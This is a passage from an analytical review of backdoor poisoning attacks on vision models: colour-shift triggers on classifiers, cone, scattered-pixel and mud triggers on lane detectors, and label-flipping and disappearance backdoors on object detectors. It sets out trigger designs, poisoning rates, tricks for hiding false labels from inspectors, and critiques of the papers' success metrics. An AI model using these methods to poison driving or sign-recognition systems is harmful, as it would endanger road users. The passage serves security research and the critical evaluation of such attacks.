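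A small colour shift is hard for a network to learn, but a large one looks unnatural. To compare candidates, Jiang and colleagues briefly trained a substitute network on images with each shift and measured its remaining loss on the poisoned images. A low loss meant the network was learning the shift quickly. They added a penalty if the shifted images differed too much from the originals on three similarity scores, including LPIPS. A search program then moved a group of candidates step by step towards the best ones found so far.

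With 5% of the training images poisoned, the colour shifts chosen by the search had success rates of 96.27% to 99.70% on four datasets. Random shifts reached 83.54% to 92.02%, so the search helped, but much of the effect came from using any colour shift at all. Clean accuracy fell from 90.05% to 89.77% on CIFAR-10 and by 2.6 points on ImageNet.

A longer journal version, *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), compares attack success rates in six colour spaces. LAB and LUV are designed so that equal distances between colours correspond roughly to equal differences for the human eye. Both build on XYZ, an older standard.

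| Colour space | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 90.32% | 92.83% | 99.34% | 93.44% |
| HSV | 94.26% | 93.15% | 96.04% | 91.02% |
| LAB | 97.44% | 96.74% | 97.94% | 93.43% |
| YCbCr | 93.50% | 82.95% | 97.22% | 96.71% |
| XYZ | 99.16% | 97.84% | 96.68% | 98.08% |
| LUV | 97.55% | 96.27% | 99.70% | 98.16% |

No colour space is best on all four datasets. A uniform shift in RGB is also a uniform shift in YCbCr, so the searches in these two spaces could choose from almost the same set of triggers. Yet their results on CIFAR-100 differ by about ten points, likely because of the path each search took, the limits on the shift and chance in training. Differences of a few points between the other spaces are therefore weak evidence that one of them suits the attack better.

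The information in the shift lies largely in the colours. When Jiang and colleagues turned the test images grey and recoloured them with another network, the attack's success rate fell to between 3.01% and 7.32%. The classifier had also trained on images with varied colours, but that training alone left the rate at about 90%.

### Why the shift outlasts compression

Jiang and colleagues reported that saving the CIFAR-10 test images as JPEG files at 75% quality reduced the colour shift's success rate only from 97.55% to 96.89%. For a *BadNets* patch, the rate fell from 99.98% to 41.56%. The compression also lowered both models' clean accuracy by about eight points.

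The way JPEG works suggests a reason. It converts the image to YCbCr, and many programs then halve the resolution of the colour channels, Cb and Cr. JPEG divides each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 values and describes each block by its average and the strengths of 63 wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine checkerboards. It then rounds these numbers. With the usual rounding tables at 75% quality, this changes a block's average brightness by no more than about half a level out of 255. The rounding is about six times as coarse for the finest pattern.

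JPEG preserves a uniform colour shift well because the shift changes only the average values of each pixel block. A small square has sharp edges, which JPEG represents with many fine patterns. Rounding these patterns blurs the square and can alter its colours.

Using fewer colour values does not remove the shift either. Jiang and colleagues reduced each channel from 256 values to 16, and the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was still 97.12%. The 16 values are 17 levels apart, so a shift of 5 levels would leave most pixels unchanged but move roughly 30% of them up a whole step. The average over the image would still rise by about 5 levels.

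However, a trigger that covers the whole image does not always survive compression. A photo-filter trigger, which also changes colours everywhere, fell from 99.14% to 23.16%. Jiang and colleagues attribute their trigger's advantage partly to its search for colour shifts that networks learn easily, whereas the filter is fixed. Photo filters can also alter contrast and fine detail, which may explain some of the difference. Testing randomly chosen colour shifts under compression would show how much the search contributes.

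### What lighting and cameras do to the colour

The RGB values of a sticker in a photograph depend on the light as well as the paint. The sticker reflects a certain fraction of the light at each wavelength, and the camera records the reflected light. The image file then stores the recorded intensities on a nonlinear scale, which gives dark tones more of the 256 levels than a linear scale would.

Suppose the green square from the start of this section has the RGB values (102, 179, 92) in full light. With half the light and the same camera settings, the standard RGB curve gives (73, 131, 65). In YCbCr, the colour changes from (146, 97, 97) to about (106, 105, 104). Dimmer light changes all three values, even though YCbCr stores brightness separately in Y.

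A change in lighting also multiplies the light from each surface, so it changes pixel values by different amounts, unlike the uniform shift that Jiang and colleagues used. In the same example, white paper drops from 255 to 188 while a perfectly black surface stays at 0.

A camera may undo part of the change that lighting makes to a trigger's colour. Automatic exposure brightens a dark scene, and white balance rescales the colour channels so that grey objects look grey under a yellowish lamp. These corrections apply to the whole picture or large parts of it, so a sticker in shadow can stay darker than the same sticker in the sun.

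A trigger with one exact colour is likely to stop matching its palette under such conditions. A palette with many browns, like the one for the mud trigger, already covers some of the variation. Halving the light on the square that Li and colleagues tested would lower its grey value from 128 to about 92, and it was lower values that weakened the backdoor. However, their test darkened only the trigger, whereas a shadow usually darkens the surroundings too.

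Colour-shift triggers can also fail when something else changes the colours. Jiang and colleagues (2023) added a random colour shift to each test image as a possible defence. On CIFAR-10, shifts of up to 0.1 in each coordinate, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the attack's success rate from 97.55% to 83.14%. Shifts of up to 0.2 cut it to 64.21%, but clean accuracy also fell to 72.60%. They report that the defence worked only when the random shift was opposite to the trigger and cancelled it. Bluish light might also cancel a trigger that makes images yellower.

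The journal paper also reports a camera test of the attack, using a stop sign and three coloured filters in front of the lens. The success rates were 96.27%, 98.65% and 98.06%. Clean accuracy differed between the filters, which suggests that each had a separate model. The paper does not give the number of photographs or the lighting conditions, so the test shows that a filter can activate such a backdoor, but not how reliably it would do so as the light changes through the day.

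## Lane detectors that draw the lines in the wrong place

A lane detector takes a picture from a car's front camera and returns the lines that border the lanes. Driver-assistance systems use these lines to keep the car in the middle of its lane, so a backdoor that shifts the detected lines can steer the car off course.

The detector returns a list of points for each line. TuSimple, a dataset of motorway pictures 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, labels each line by its column in a fixed set of rows. A line might pass through the (column, row) points (400, 600), (480, 500) and (560, 400).

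In *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, Sato and Chen distinguish four ways of finding these points. Segmentation detectors, such as SCNN and RESA, decide for every pixel whether it lies on a line. Row-wise detectors, such as UltraFast, pick the most likely position in each row. Anchor-based detectors, such as LaneATT and ADNet, start from straight candidate lines and adjust them sideways. Curve-fitting detectors, such as PolyLaneNet, compute the coefficients of a curve. All four can learn from the same labels, so an attacker who only changes labels does not need to know which kind the victim will train.

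### Removing, shifting, rotating and straightening a line

Let a line l be the set of points {p₁, …, pₘ}. To remove the lines, the attacker replaces each one with the empty set:

l′ = ∅

Liao and colleagues also set a separate value that records whether the line exists from 1 to 0. To shift the lines 60 pixels to the right, the attacker adds 60 to every column and leaves the rows alone:

p′ⱼ = pⱼ + (60, 0) for j = 1, …, m

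The three points above become (460, 600), (540, 500) and (620, 400).

The same number of pixels covers more road further from the car. Suppose a lane 3.6 metres wide spans 720 pixels near the bottom of the picture and 180 pixels higher up. Shifting the detected lane 60 pixels to the right then moves it 0.3 metres near the bottom and 1.2 metres higher up, so a steering program would treat the lane as veering right.

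To rotate the lines, the attacker keeps the first point of each line in place and turns the others around it by a chosen angle. To straighten a line, the attacker fits a straight line to its first few points and moves the later points onto it, which removes the bend. Zhang and colleagues discard any point that falls outside the picture.

### Two traffic cones

The first of three studies of such attacks, *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022), used two traffic cones as the trigger. The researchers inserted the cones into TuSimple pictures, one upright and one on its side, in the neighbouring lane and close to the line. A single cone is common on roads, but the researchers found no such pair in the traffic datasets they inspected, so ordinary roadworks should rarely activate the backdoor.

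The researchers gave the line near the cones a false direction and poisoned between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images (0.6% to 2.8%). They measured the effect by the rotation angle, which is the angle, measured from the car, between its true destination and the predicted one. The destination is the point midway between the far ends of the two lane lines. The table gives the average rotation angle on 50 pictures with cones.

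| Detector | No backdoor | 20 poisoned images | 100 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 1.2° | 22.3° | 24.6° |
| LaneATT | 0.9° | 24.6° | 25.4° |
| UltraFast | 0.8° | 15.8° | 20.8° |
| PolyLaneNet | 3.1° | 23.4° | 24.6° |

The first column is a control. The cones hardly affect a detector without a backdoor, so the large angles come from the backdoor. On clean images, the backdoored detectors were off by 0.5° to 2.8° on average. Twenty poisoned images had nearly as large an effect as a hundred, except on UltraFast.

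An average angle does not show how often the attack worked. An average of 25° could mean that the lane turned by 25° in every picture, or that it turned by 50° in half of them and not at all in the rest. Han and colleagues mention a success rate of about 96% in their introduction, but they report their results as average angles and set no threshold for counting an angle as a success.

A second version of the attack hides the false labels from human inspectors. Detectors shrink pictures before analysing them, so an attacker can prepare a picture whose content changes when it is shrunk. At full size, the picture shows an ordinary bend with correct lines and no cones. The shrunken copy shows a bend in the opposite direction, with cones, but keeps the original label. Backdoored detectors turned the lane by 21.3° to 34.9° on average, compared with at most 4.3° for detectors without a backdoor.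 To build such a picture, the attacker has to know or guess how the victim's software shrinks images.

Han and colleagues also drove two vehicles on real roads and in a car park. In one run, the vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and hit trees beside the road. They show pictures and videos of these tests but do not report how many runs they did or how many succeeded.

### Scattered brown pixels in changed conditions

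Han and colleagues' cones had to be arranged and positioned in a particular way, but a moving car's camera captures objects from changing distances and angles. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues therefore tested how well triggers work after such changes. They compared BadLANE, their scatter of brown pixels, with the cones, the white *BadNets* square and a blended image.

The BadLANE experiments poisoned 10% of the TuSimple training images with each trigger and shifted the lines in the labels by 60 pixels. BadLANE lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 0.8 percentage points on LaneATT, RESA and UFLD v2 (a later version of UltraFast), and by 2.1 points on PolyLaneNet, from 91.13% to 89.04%.

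Instead of angles, Zhang and colleagues used a share of points:

ASR = Σᵢ C*ᵢ / Σᵢ S*ᵢ

S*ᵢ is the number of points in the false label of picture i, and C*ᵢ is the number of those points that the detector predicts to within 20 pixels. Clean accuracy uses the same formula with the true label. They argue that a large angle is a poor sign of success because an attacker wants the lines in a particular place, not just far from the correct one.

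The table gives the results for LaneATT. The first column is the trigger as the attacker designed it, and sunlight and shadow are simulated.

| Trigger | Unchanged | Moved | Resized | Sunlight | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 93.88% | 53.44% | 62.88% | 76.82% | 52.29% |
| Blended image | 93.32% | 52.63% | 56.94% | 54.40% | 65.62% |
| Two cones | 94.18% | 55.30% | 92.73% | 51.36% | 52.41% |
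| BadLANE | 94.43% | 86.52% | 93.00% | 92.03% | 94.07% |

All four triggers worked when nothing changed. Moving the trigger weakened the three fixed ones most consistently, which matches the earlier results on classifiers. BadLANE also lost about eight points overall, although its pixels were placed randomly during training. On UFLD v2, moving the trigger lowered its score from 94.72% to 71.49%.

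Zhang and colleagues write that BadLANE had the highest success rate under every change, but their table contains two exceptions. With resized triggers on PolyLaneNet, the cones succeeded 88.31% of the time and BadLANE 70.16%. On UFLD v2, the cones were ahead by 0.05 points, which is too little to matter.

The scattered pixels probably reach the network mostly as a faint, uneven brown tint on a patch of road, rather than as separate dots. LaneATT shrinks each picture to 640 × 360, so one pixel in the smaller picture replaces a block of four. With 9% of the box filled at random, about 31% of blocks would contain at least one brown pixel, but only about one in 15,000 would contain four. This may be why the trigger's exact shape hardly matters. Changing the shape left BadLANE's score on LaneATT at 94.38%.

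### A success rate that starts at 53%

The backdoor almost completely failed when the white square was moved, although the score of 53.44% could be misread as meaning that it still worked about half the time.

PolyLaneNet shows this most clearly. Across all nine conditions, including the unchanged one, it scored between 52.60% and 52.91% with the white square and between 53.00% and 53.14% with the blended image. If the backdoors had worked, the scores would have changed in at least some conditions, as they did for all the others. PolyLaneNet probably never learned these two triggers and instead drew the true lines, which score about 53% against the shifted label.

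Detectors that find the true line should score close to zero under the published formula, because the true line is 60 pixels from the false one in every row and the tolerance is only 20 pixels. The scoring program must therefore give credit for something else.

Rows without a line are the most plausible source of the minimum score. Sato and Chen describe TuSimple's accuracy as a share of all sampled rows, and a lane line usually does not cross all of them. Suppose a label has 50 rows and the line appears in 24. If the program counts a row as correct when both the label and the prediction leave it empty, a detector that ignores the trigger gets 26 out of 50, or 52%. A tolerance that widens for slanted lines would raise the minimum further. Both explanations are inferences from the scores, because Zhang and colleagues do not report how a detector without the backdoor scores against the shifted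 labels.

A rough correction measures each score from the floor to the detector's clean accuracy, which is about as well as it can place any line. For moved triggers on LaneATT, with a floor of 52.6% and a clean accuracy of 95.0%, this gives

white square: (53.44 − 52.6) / (95.0 − 52.6) ≈ 2%

BadLANE: (86.52 − 52.6) / (95.0 − 52.6) ≈ 80%

The floor in this calculation comes from PolyLaneNet. Using LaneATT's own lowest score, 51.36%, changes the results to 5% and 81%. With either floor, the gap between the triggers grows from 33 points to more than 75. The published scores make failed attacks look half successful and understate BadLANE's advantage.

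The floor is different for each kind of false label. This table gives the average over all nine conditions for LaneATT.

| False label | White square | Blended image | Two cones | BadLANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 60 pixels | 73.55% | 70.19% | 70.47% | 92.78% |
| Rotation by 4.5° | 72.28% | 68.21% | 77.41% | 91.13% |
| Straightening | 93.20% | 93.16% | 93.24% | 93.32% |
| Removal | 28.23% | 21.26% | 39.73% | 96.87% |

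The straightening scores are almost useless for judging the backdoors. On each of the four detectors, the best and worst triggers scored within 1.1 points of each other, even though the same triggers differed widely on the other tasks. Most lane lines on a motorway are nearly straight, so straightening them changes little, and a detector unaffected by the trigger still scores about 90%. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that the true and straightened lines overlap.

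Rotation has a similar problem at small angles. Turning a vertical line by 4.5° moves a point 250 pixels above the start by only 250 × tan 4.5° ≈ 19.7 pixels, which is within the tolerance. All the points below it would count as successes even if the detector drew the true line.

The removal scores seem to start much closer to zero, since the blended image scored only 5.25% on PolyLaneNet. These scores are the clearest evidence that BadLANE works, because it scored 91.44% to 96.87% on the four detectors and no other trigger scored above 54.99%.

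Even a corrected score would not show where a car ends up. Han and colleagues rejected scores based on shares of points because two attacks with the same score can affect the driving very differently. When Sato and Chen attacked detectors without backdoors, they showed cases in which SCNN scored higher than PolyLaneNet, although SCNN's lines were badly broken up and PolyLaneNet's roughly followed the lane. The score gives equal weight to near and distant points, and to the car's own lane lines and the far line of the neighbouring lane, but steering depends mostly on the near points of the car's own lane.

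### Shape, weather and fewer poisoned images

Zhang and colleagues tested the separate effects of BadLANE's scattered pixels and the neural network that adapts its triggers to weather and light. They trained detectors without the network, and then replaced the scattered pixels with a brown 30 × 30 square in a fixed position. In the table, "Perspective" is the average over the unchanged trigger and triggers changed in position, shape, viewing angle and size. "Weather" covers sunlight, shadow, rain and snow.

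| Detector | Test | Brown square | Scattered pixels | Full BadLANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | Perspective | 71.25% | 92.31% | 92.54% |
| | Weather | 79.33% | 83.12% | 93.07% |
| UFLD v2 | Perspective | 72.02% | 91.39% | 89.84% |
| | Weather | 69.84% | 84.95% | 94.01% |
| PolyLaneNet | Perspective | 70.87% | 84.31% | 81.17% |
| | Weather | 70.47% | 75.58% | 86.07% |
| RESA | Perspective | 73.63% | 94.11% | 94.39% |
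| | Weather | 80.99% | 90.66% | 96.11% |

The scattered pixels, whose position also varied in training, account for the gains of 13 to 21 points under changes of perspective. The weather network added 5 to 10 points in changed weather and light but slightly weakened the attack on two detectors when the perspective changed.

The brown square also allows a rough comparison of colours. On PolyLaneNet, it averaged 70.87% in the perspective test, while the white square averaged 52.78% and had no apparent effect. On LaneATT, the white square did better, with 76.00% to the brown one's 71.25%. The squares may have been in different places, so position could also explain the difference.

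At a poisoning rate of 1%, about 36 images, BadLANE averaged 74.13% on LaneATT, 84.69% on UFLD v2, 66.82% on PolyLaneNet and 88.20% on RESA. Measured from a floor of 52.6%, these scores become roughly 50%, 74%, 38% and 81%. At this rate, the attack was strong on UFLD v2 and RESA and much weaker on LaneATT and PolyLaneNet. Raising the rate to 5% brought LaneATT to 92.22%, and higher rates added little.

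### Generated mud on city roads

In 2025, Liao and colleagues repeated the comparison on a harder dataset, CULane, which has about 88,000 training images of busy city traffic, each 1,640 pixels wide and 590 high. Their attack, DBALD, adds generated mud or a small cone to the road. They assume the attacker knows which detector the victim will train.

Ten percent of the images were poisoned. The table gives the CULane results for mud triggers meant to shift the lane lines by 60 pixels or remove them. For removal, the score is the share of lines that disappear.

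| Detector | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, DBALD | Shift, BadLANE | Shift, DBALD | Removal, BadLANE | Removal, DBALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.01% | 74.20% | 54.15% | 74.19% | 64.33% | 81.65% |
| ADNet | 85.51% | 82.37% | 65.95% | 68.17% | 36.61% | 66.49% |
| SCNN | 69.75% | 68.75% | 62.94% | 68.69% | 72.28% | 76.19% |
| RESA | 78.98% | 77.39% | 68.23% | 76.86% | 75.39% | 78.15% |

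On three detectors, DBALD's score for shifting the lane lines is almost as high as the detectors' accuracy on clean images. These detectors placed the false lines about as accurately as they place true ones, so a score of 74% can mean that the attack almost completely succeeded.

The backdoors lowered clean accuracy more on CULane than on TuSimple. On CULane, DBALD lowered ADNet's accuracy by 3.1 points, BadLANE lowered RESA's by 6.2, and the blended image lowered ADNet's by 11.1. On TuSimple, no trigger lowered accuracy by more than 2.9 points. Small changes mean little, because a RESA detector with 1% poisoning was a full point more accurate than the one with no backdoor.

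BadLANE scored much lower on CULane than on TuSimple. For the shift on LaneATT, Liao and colleagues report 89.76% on TuSimple and 54.15% on CULane. They attribute the drop to CULane's cluttered scenes. In the text, they give BadLANE's average on TuSimple as 90.84%, but their table lists 89.51% for BadLANE and 90.84% for DBALD.

The drop of 36 points exaggerates the change, because clean accuracy also fell, from 96.18% on TuSimple to 73.78% on CULane, and a failed attack scores lower on CULane. DBALD's shift attack scored 32.15% there with triggers of only 10 × 10 pixels, so a failed attack presumably scores no more than that. On a scale where a failed attack is 0% and clean accuracy is 100%, BadLANE's success would be about 85% on TuSimple and between 53% and 73% on CULane, which is still a clear decline but a smaller one.

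The scale may also differ for other reasons. Liao and colleagues applied TuSimple's 20-pixel rule to CULane, whose images are wider, so 20 pixels is a smaller share of the width. CULane results are usually based on the overlap between lines. For example, MMDetection's culane metric treats each line as a band 30 pixels wide and by default requires an overlap of 0.5.

Results from the two papers are not interchangeable, even on TuSimple. With the same trigger size, corner and poisoning rate, the white square scored 93.88% on LaneATT in Zhang and colleagues' unchanged condition but 75.63% in Liao and colleagues' test.

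The mud was less effective in darkness. Its score for the shift was 5 to 7 points lower at night than in normal light, while the cone's was 2 to 4 points lower. Some of this drop reflects the detectors performing worse in the dark, where RESA's clean accuracy fell from 84.77% to 77.37%.

DBALD also worked with fewer poisoned images. At a stated poisoning rate of 1%, it scored 64.27% on LaneATT and 68.23% on RESA. Liao and colleagues give this rate as 177 images, which is 1% of about 17,700 but only 0.2% of CULane's full training set, so they either used a subset or poisoned fewer images than the rate suggests.

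### How much the heatmap adds

DBALD chooses the trigger's position with a heatmap of the detector's sensitivity. For each pixel, the heatmap adds up how strongly the loss L reacts to a small change in each of the three colour values:

M(i, j) = Σₖ | ∂L / ∂xᵢⱼₖ |

Liao and colleagues score each pixel by adding up how much the loss would change if its red, green or blue value rose by one unit, ignoring whether each change is positive or negative. A pixel with changes of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.05 scores 0.35. They compare a few hundred possible patches of road and choose the one with the highest scores. The loss measures whether the detector finds the lines in removal attacks, and where it puts them in shift and rotation attacks.

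To test the heatmap, they also trained detectors on images with randomly placed mud.

| Detector | False label | Random place | Heatmap | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | Removal | 80.97% | 81.65% | 0.68 |
| | Rotation | 70.16% | 73.45% | 3.29 |
| | Shift | 68.52% | 74.19% | 5.67 |
| RESA | Removal | 74.23% | 78.15% | 3.92 |
| | Rotation | 58.26% | 65.15% | 6.89 |
| | Shift | 69.37% | 76.86% | 7.49 |

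The average gain is 3.21 points on LaneATT and 6.10 on RESA. Liao and colleagues report 6.77 for RESA, which does not match their table.

On LaneATT, most of DBALD's advantage over BadLANE comes from the generated mud rather than the heatmap used to place it. Randomly placed mud scored 68.52% for the shift, 14 points more than BadLANE, and the heatmap added less than six. The mud may be easier to learn because it is more solid and because its 40 × 40 patch can hold up to 1,600 altered pixels, compared with BadLANE's 900. On RESA, randomly placed mud was only about one point ahead of BadLANE, and the heatmap accounted for nearly all the rest of DBALD's advantage.

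Much of the gain also depends on knowing the victim's detector. When Liao and colleagues used LaneATT's heatmap to place the mud and attacked RESA, the score for the shift was 71.49%, which is 2.1 points above random placement. Using RESA's own heatmap raised the score by 7.5 points over random placement.

They suggest that a well-placed trigger attracts more of the network's attention during training. They report that the trigger region received 47.39% of the attention with heatmap placement and 44.13% with random placement, compared with 41.58% on clean images. The clean-image figure is hard to interpret, because a 40 × 40 patch covers less than 0.2% of a CULane picture. The success rates are better evidence than this explanation that placement helps.

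### A small robot and a hundred photographs

Zhang and colleagues tested BadLANE on a Jetbot, a small robot car, which drove at 1 km/h along a straight road in an indoor model landscape. Its LaneATT detector had the backdoor. The triggers were mud-patterned stickers the size of an A4 sheet, placed at random on the road, or dirt on up to 10% of the camera lens. A run counted as a success for the attacker if the robot left its lane. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of runs:

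| Camera and light | Clean road and lens | Stickers | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, normal indoor light | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Tilted down 30° | 1 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Level, bright light | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

In the clean runs, which had no trigger, the robot usually stayed in its lane. The runs provide direct evidence about driving, which the point scores cannot. Each cell has only 20 runs, so differences such as 15 against 17 may be due to chance.

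The test lacks a control that Han and colleagues had in their digital experiment, a clean detector (one with no backdoor) shown the same triggers. Dirt on a lens can hide part of a line, and a large brown sticker might confuse even a clean detector. Sato and Chen attacked clean detectors with patterns designed to resemble a dirty road. Those patterns came from a search for weaknesses and the stickers did not, so a robot with a clean detector would probably have handled the stickers better. But without the control, the share of failures caused by the backdoor is unknown.

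Liao and colleagues tested a backdoored LaneATT, meant to shift the lines, on 100 photographs with two types of cone, taken by day and night on four closed roads. They report a success rate of 57%, and consider the drop from the digital tests unsurprising because the detector had not been trained on pictures from these roads. On a further 50 photographs with mud, the success rate was 62%.

They do not explain how they counted the 57%. If it is the share of points near the false line, as in their other tests, its meaning depends on the score a failed attack would get. It would be barely better than a failed attack on TuSimple's scale, but could be a substantial success on CULane's. If it is instead the share of photographs in which the lines moved, the attack worked on 57% of them. The round numbers weakly suggest this second reading, since 62% of 50 photographs is exactly 31 and the digital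 scores have two decimal places.

Liao and colleagues also report no control for the 57%. Testing the backdoored detector on photographs of the same roads without the cones would show how often it misplaces the lines on unfamiliar roads anyway, and testing a detector without the backdoor on the photographs with cones would show how much the cones themselves interfere. When they digitally added rain, blur or obstructions to the photographs, the rate fell to between 45% and 49%. They call this a slight drop, but without a baseline, it could be a large part of the backdoor's effect.

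## Object detection, segmentation, pose estimation and vision-language models

A lane detector outputs only lane lines, so most attacks on it move lines that it would have drawn anyway. An object detector returns a list of labelled objects, and an attacker can change the labels, delete entries or add new ones.

Each detection consists of a box, a class and a confidence score. To check a detection, a tester compares its box with the true box using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Testers commonly require an IoU of at least 0.5 for a match.

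The usual measure of clean performance is mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Average precision summarises precision over all levels of recall for one class, and mAP is its mean over the classes. mAP depends on the minimum IoU required for a box to count as correct, which is 0.5 for mAP@50. A stricter version averages the results for minimums from 0.5 to 0.95 and gives much lower numbers.

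### The yellow square on a stop sign

In 2017, Gu and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign model, the detector Faster R-CNN, which first proposes boxes that might contain a sign and then classifies their contents. The dataset had 8,612 US road images with stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Its labels included each sign's box, which the researchers used to put the trigger at the bottom of the sign and scale it to roughly the size of a Post-it note. The trigger's position was therefore fixed relative to the sign rather than the image. The labels did not record the sign's angle, so the trigger did not tilt with it.

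The backdoored detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Small pictures of a bomb and a flower worked slightly better as triggers, at 94.2% and 93.7%. The bomb also caused the largest drop in accuracy on clean images, from 88.3% to 76.3% for speed-limit signs, the target class.

In a second attack, the false label was a random wrong class. The researchers also tested a network without the backdoor on images with the yellow square, and its average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored network's accuracy on the same kind of image was 1.3%. The square alone therefore accounts for about eight points of the error, and the backdoor for nearly all the rest.

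The backdoor partly survived retraining on Swedish signs. The trigger lowered the retrained network's accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.5 points for a network without the backdoor that was retrained the same way.

Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed the sign. The backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a real note can activate the backdoor, but a single photograph cannot show how often it would do so at other distances or in other light.

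### Misnamed, erased and invented objects

*BadDet*, a 2022 paper by Chan and colleagues, extended these attacks to the whole list of objects. Dunnett and colleagues, who call it the first work on backdoors in object detection, list its four kinds of attack:

- Region misclassification gives a false label to the object that carries the trigger, as with the stop sign.
- Global misclassification uses one trigger to change the label of every object in the picture.
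- Object disappearance removes an object from the output.
- Object generation makes the detector return an object that is not there.

To plant these backdoors by poisoning the training data, an attacker changes class labels for region or global misclassification, deletes a bounding box from the labels for object disappearance, and adds one for object generation. The trigger for region misclassification has to be on the affected object, but the trigger for global misclassification or object generation can be anywhere in the picture.

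### False labels that leave the true one in place

Dunnett and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated how well these attacks work. A detector can return two boxes for the same sign, one labelled "stop" and one "speed limit". The usual success rate counts this as a success, although a car's software could still act on the correct label. They therefore report a second number, the true detection rate (TDR):

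ASR for false labels = triggered objects detected as the target class / all triggered objects

TDR = triggered objects still detected as their true class / all triggered objects

For disappearance, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered objects that the detector no longer returns under their true class. All three measures use a minimum intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5, and the tester puts the trigger on one object at a time.

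They compared the original BadDet attack with their own, BadDet+, on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs.

| Detector | BadDet, ASR | BadDet, TDR | BadDet+, ASR | BadDet+, TDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.45% | 75.94% | 99.28% | 2.78% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.48% | 44.74% | 99.45% | 3.18% |
| DINO | 99.26% | 58.34% | 97.27% | 1.54% |

The two attacks have almost equal success rates. On FCOS, however, the detector still found 75.94% of the objects under their true class, so BadDet replaced the true label with the false one on at most 24.06%.

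Some earlier studies measured object disappearance by the fall in mAP on triggered images, but mAP also falls when a detector returns duplicate or badly placed boxes. A 2023 attack called UBA reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP on triggered images to 3.75, although only 44.35% of the objects disappeared. UBA's false labels were boxes with no width or height, and the detector often produced stray boxes near the objects.

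Tests with triggers of one size also overstated how well an attack worked. The Align attack used a trigger of the same size on every object, near or far. When Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to the object instead, the attack's success rate on Faster R-CNN dropped from 61.81% to 38.23%. Training with triggers of random sizes eliminated this drop, with success rates of 61.63% at the fixed size and 61.93% when scaled.

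### What BadDet+ adds to the poisoned data

BadDet+ adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a predicted box overlaps a triggered object and still has a high confidence score for the object's true class. If the object has a false label in the training data, the detector learns only that label. If it has no label, the detector treats it as background, so disappearance becomes a special case of misclassification.

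Dunnett and colleagues argue that an attacker who can poison data but does not control training cannot plant reliable backdoors in many detectors. Even when they poisoned every eligible image using the BadDet attack, FCOS and Faster R-CNN produced duplicate labels.

The suggested cause is how detectors match predictions to objects during training. FCOS and Faster R-CNN match several predicted boxes to one object, so some can keep the true label, whereas DINO and YOLOv5 match only one. In disappearance attacks, the few boxes the attacker wants turned into background add little to a loss that already includes a huge number of background boxes. The matching explanation fits the results on traffic signs, where BadDet left far fewer true labels on DINO and YOLOv5 than on the other two detectors. It fits the COCO results less well, since BadDet left more true labels on DINO there than on Faster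 R-CNN.

The loss of accuracy that BadDet+ caused on clean COCO images also depended on the detector. With the disappearance backdoor, the stricter mAP fell from 39.2 to 38.0 on FCOS and from 37.0 to 36.1 on Faster R-CNN, but from 50.4 to 44.4 on DINO. A user who knew DINO's published score would probably notice the 6-point drop.

To test physical triggers, Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on street photographs with a blue square placed at random within each triggered sign. They then ran the detectors on an existing set of photographs in which real signs carry such a square. The table gives the results for BadDet+.

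| Detector | False label, digital: ASR / TDR | False label, physical: ASR / TDR | Disappearance, digital | Disappearance, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.13% / 16.96% | 80.59% / 39.69% | 83.68% | 62.25% |
| Faster R-CNN | 97.04% / 9.13% | 85.77% / 28.77% | 89.38% | 63.20% |
| DINO | 90.43% / 5.39% | 80.78% / 19.03% | 92.31% | 76.75% |
| YOLOv5 | 87.04% / 14.00% | 67.43% / 34.63% | 87.08% | 68.80% |

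The physical triggers made signs disappear in 62% to 77% of cases. These figures could include signs that any detector would miss, but probably only a few, at least for Faster R-CNN, because UBA scored only 0.49% with that detector on the same photographs.

On FCOS, the physical ASR and TDR for false labels add up to 120.28%, so at least a fifth of the signs got both labels. The original BadDet was much worse in this respect on Faster R-CNN. Its physical ASR was 97.75% and its TDR 99.54%, which means the detector returned both labels for at least 97% of the signs. On YOLOv5, however, BadDet beat BadDet+ on both measures, with an ASR of 81.20% and a TDR of 17.88%.

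The researchers made each square a tenth as wide as the object's shorter side and discarded squares under four pixels wide, so the digital tests also exclude objects less than 40 pixels across. Distant signs are often smaller than this. Within these limits, the colour of the square mattered less than the choice of attack.

### A mug anywhere in the picture

Dunnett and colleagues varied the trigger's position within a sign. *DETOUR* tests triggers anywhere in the picture, at different sizes and from different viewing angles, on the transformer-based detector DETR. The attacker trains and publishes the model, poisoning 30% of the images to make it mislabel objects or 70% to make it miss them.

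The researchers first tested how well a fixed trigger works when it is moved or resized. They trained DETR with a small pattern in the top left corner of images 640 pixels wide and high, then tried the pattern in 144 places. The average success rate was only 3.6% to 4.4%, depending on the size of the pattern. Resizing also made the trigger less effective. A trigger 50 pixels wide worked 87% of the time at that size, about 70% when enlarged to 100 pixels, and less than 10% when reduced to 10.

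Training with two positions raised the average over the image from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.43%, depending on the pair. Liu and colleagues also found that the choice of training positions mattered in transformer classifiers.

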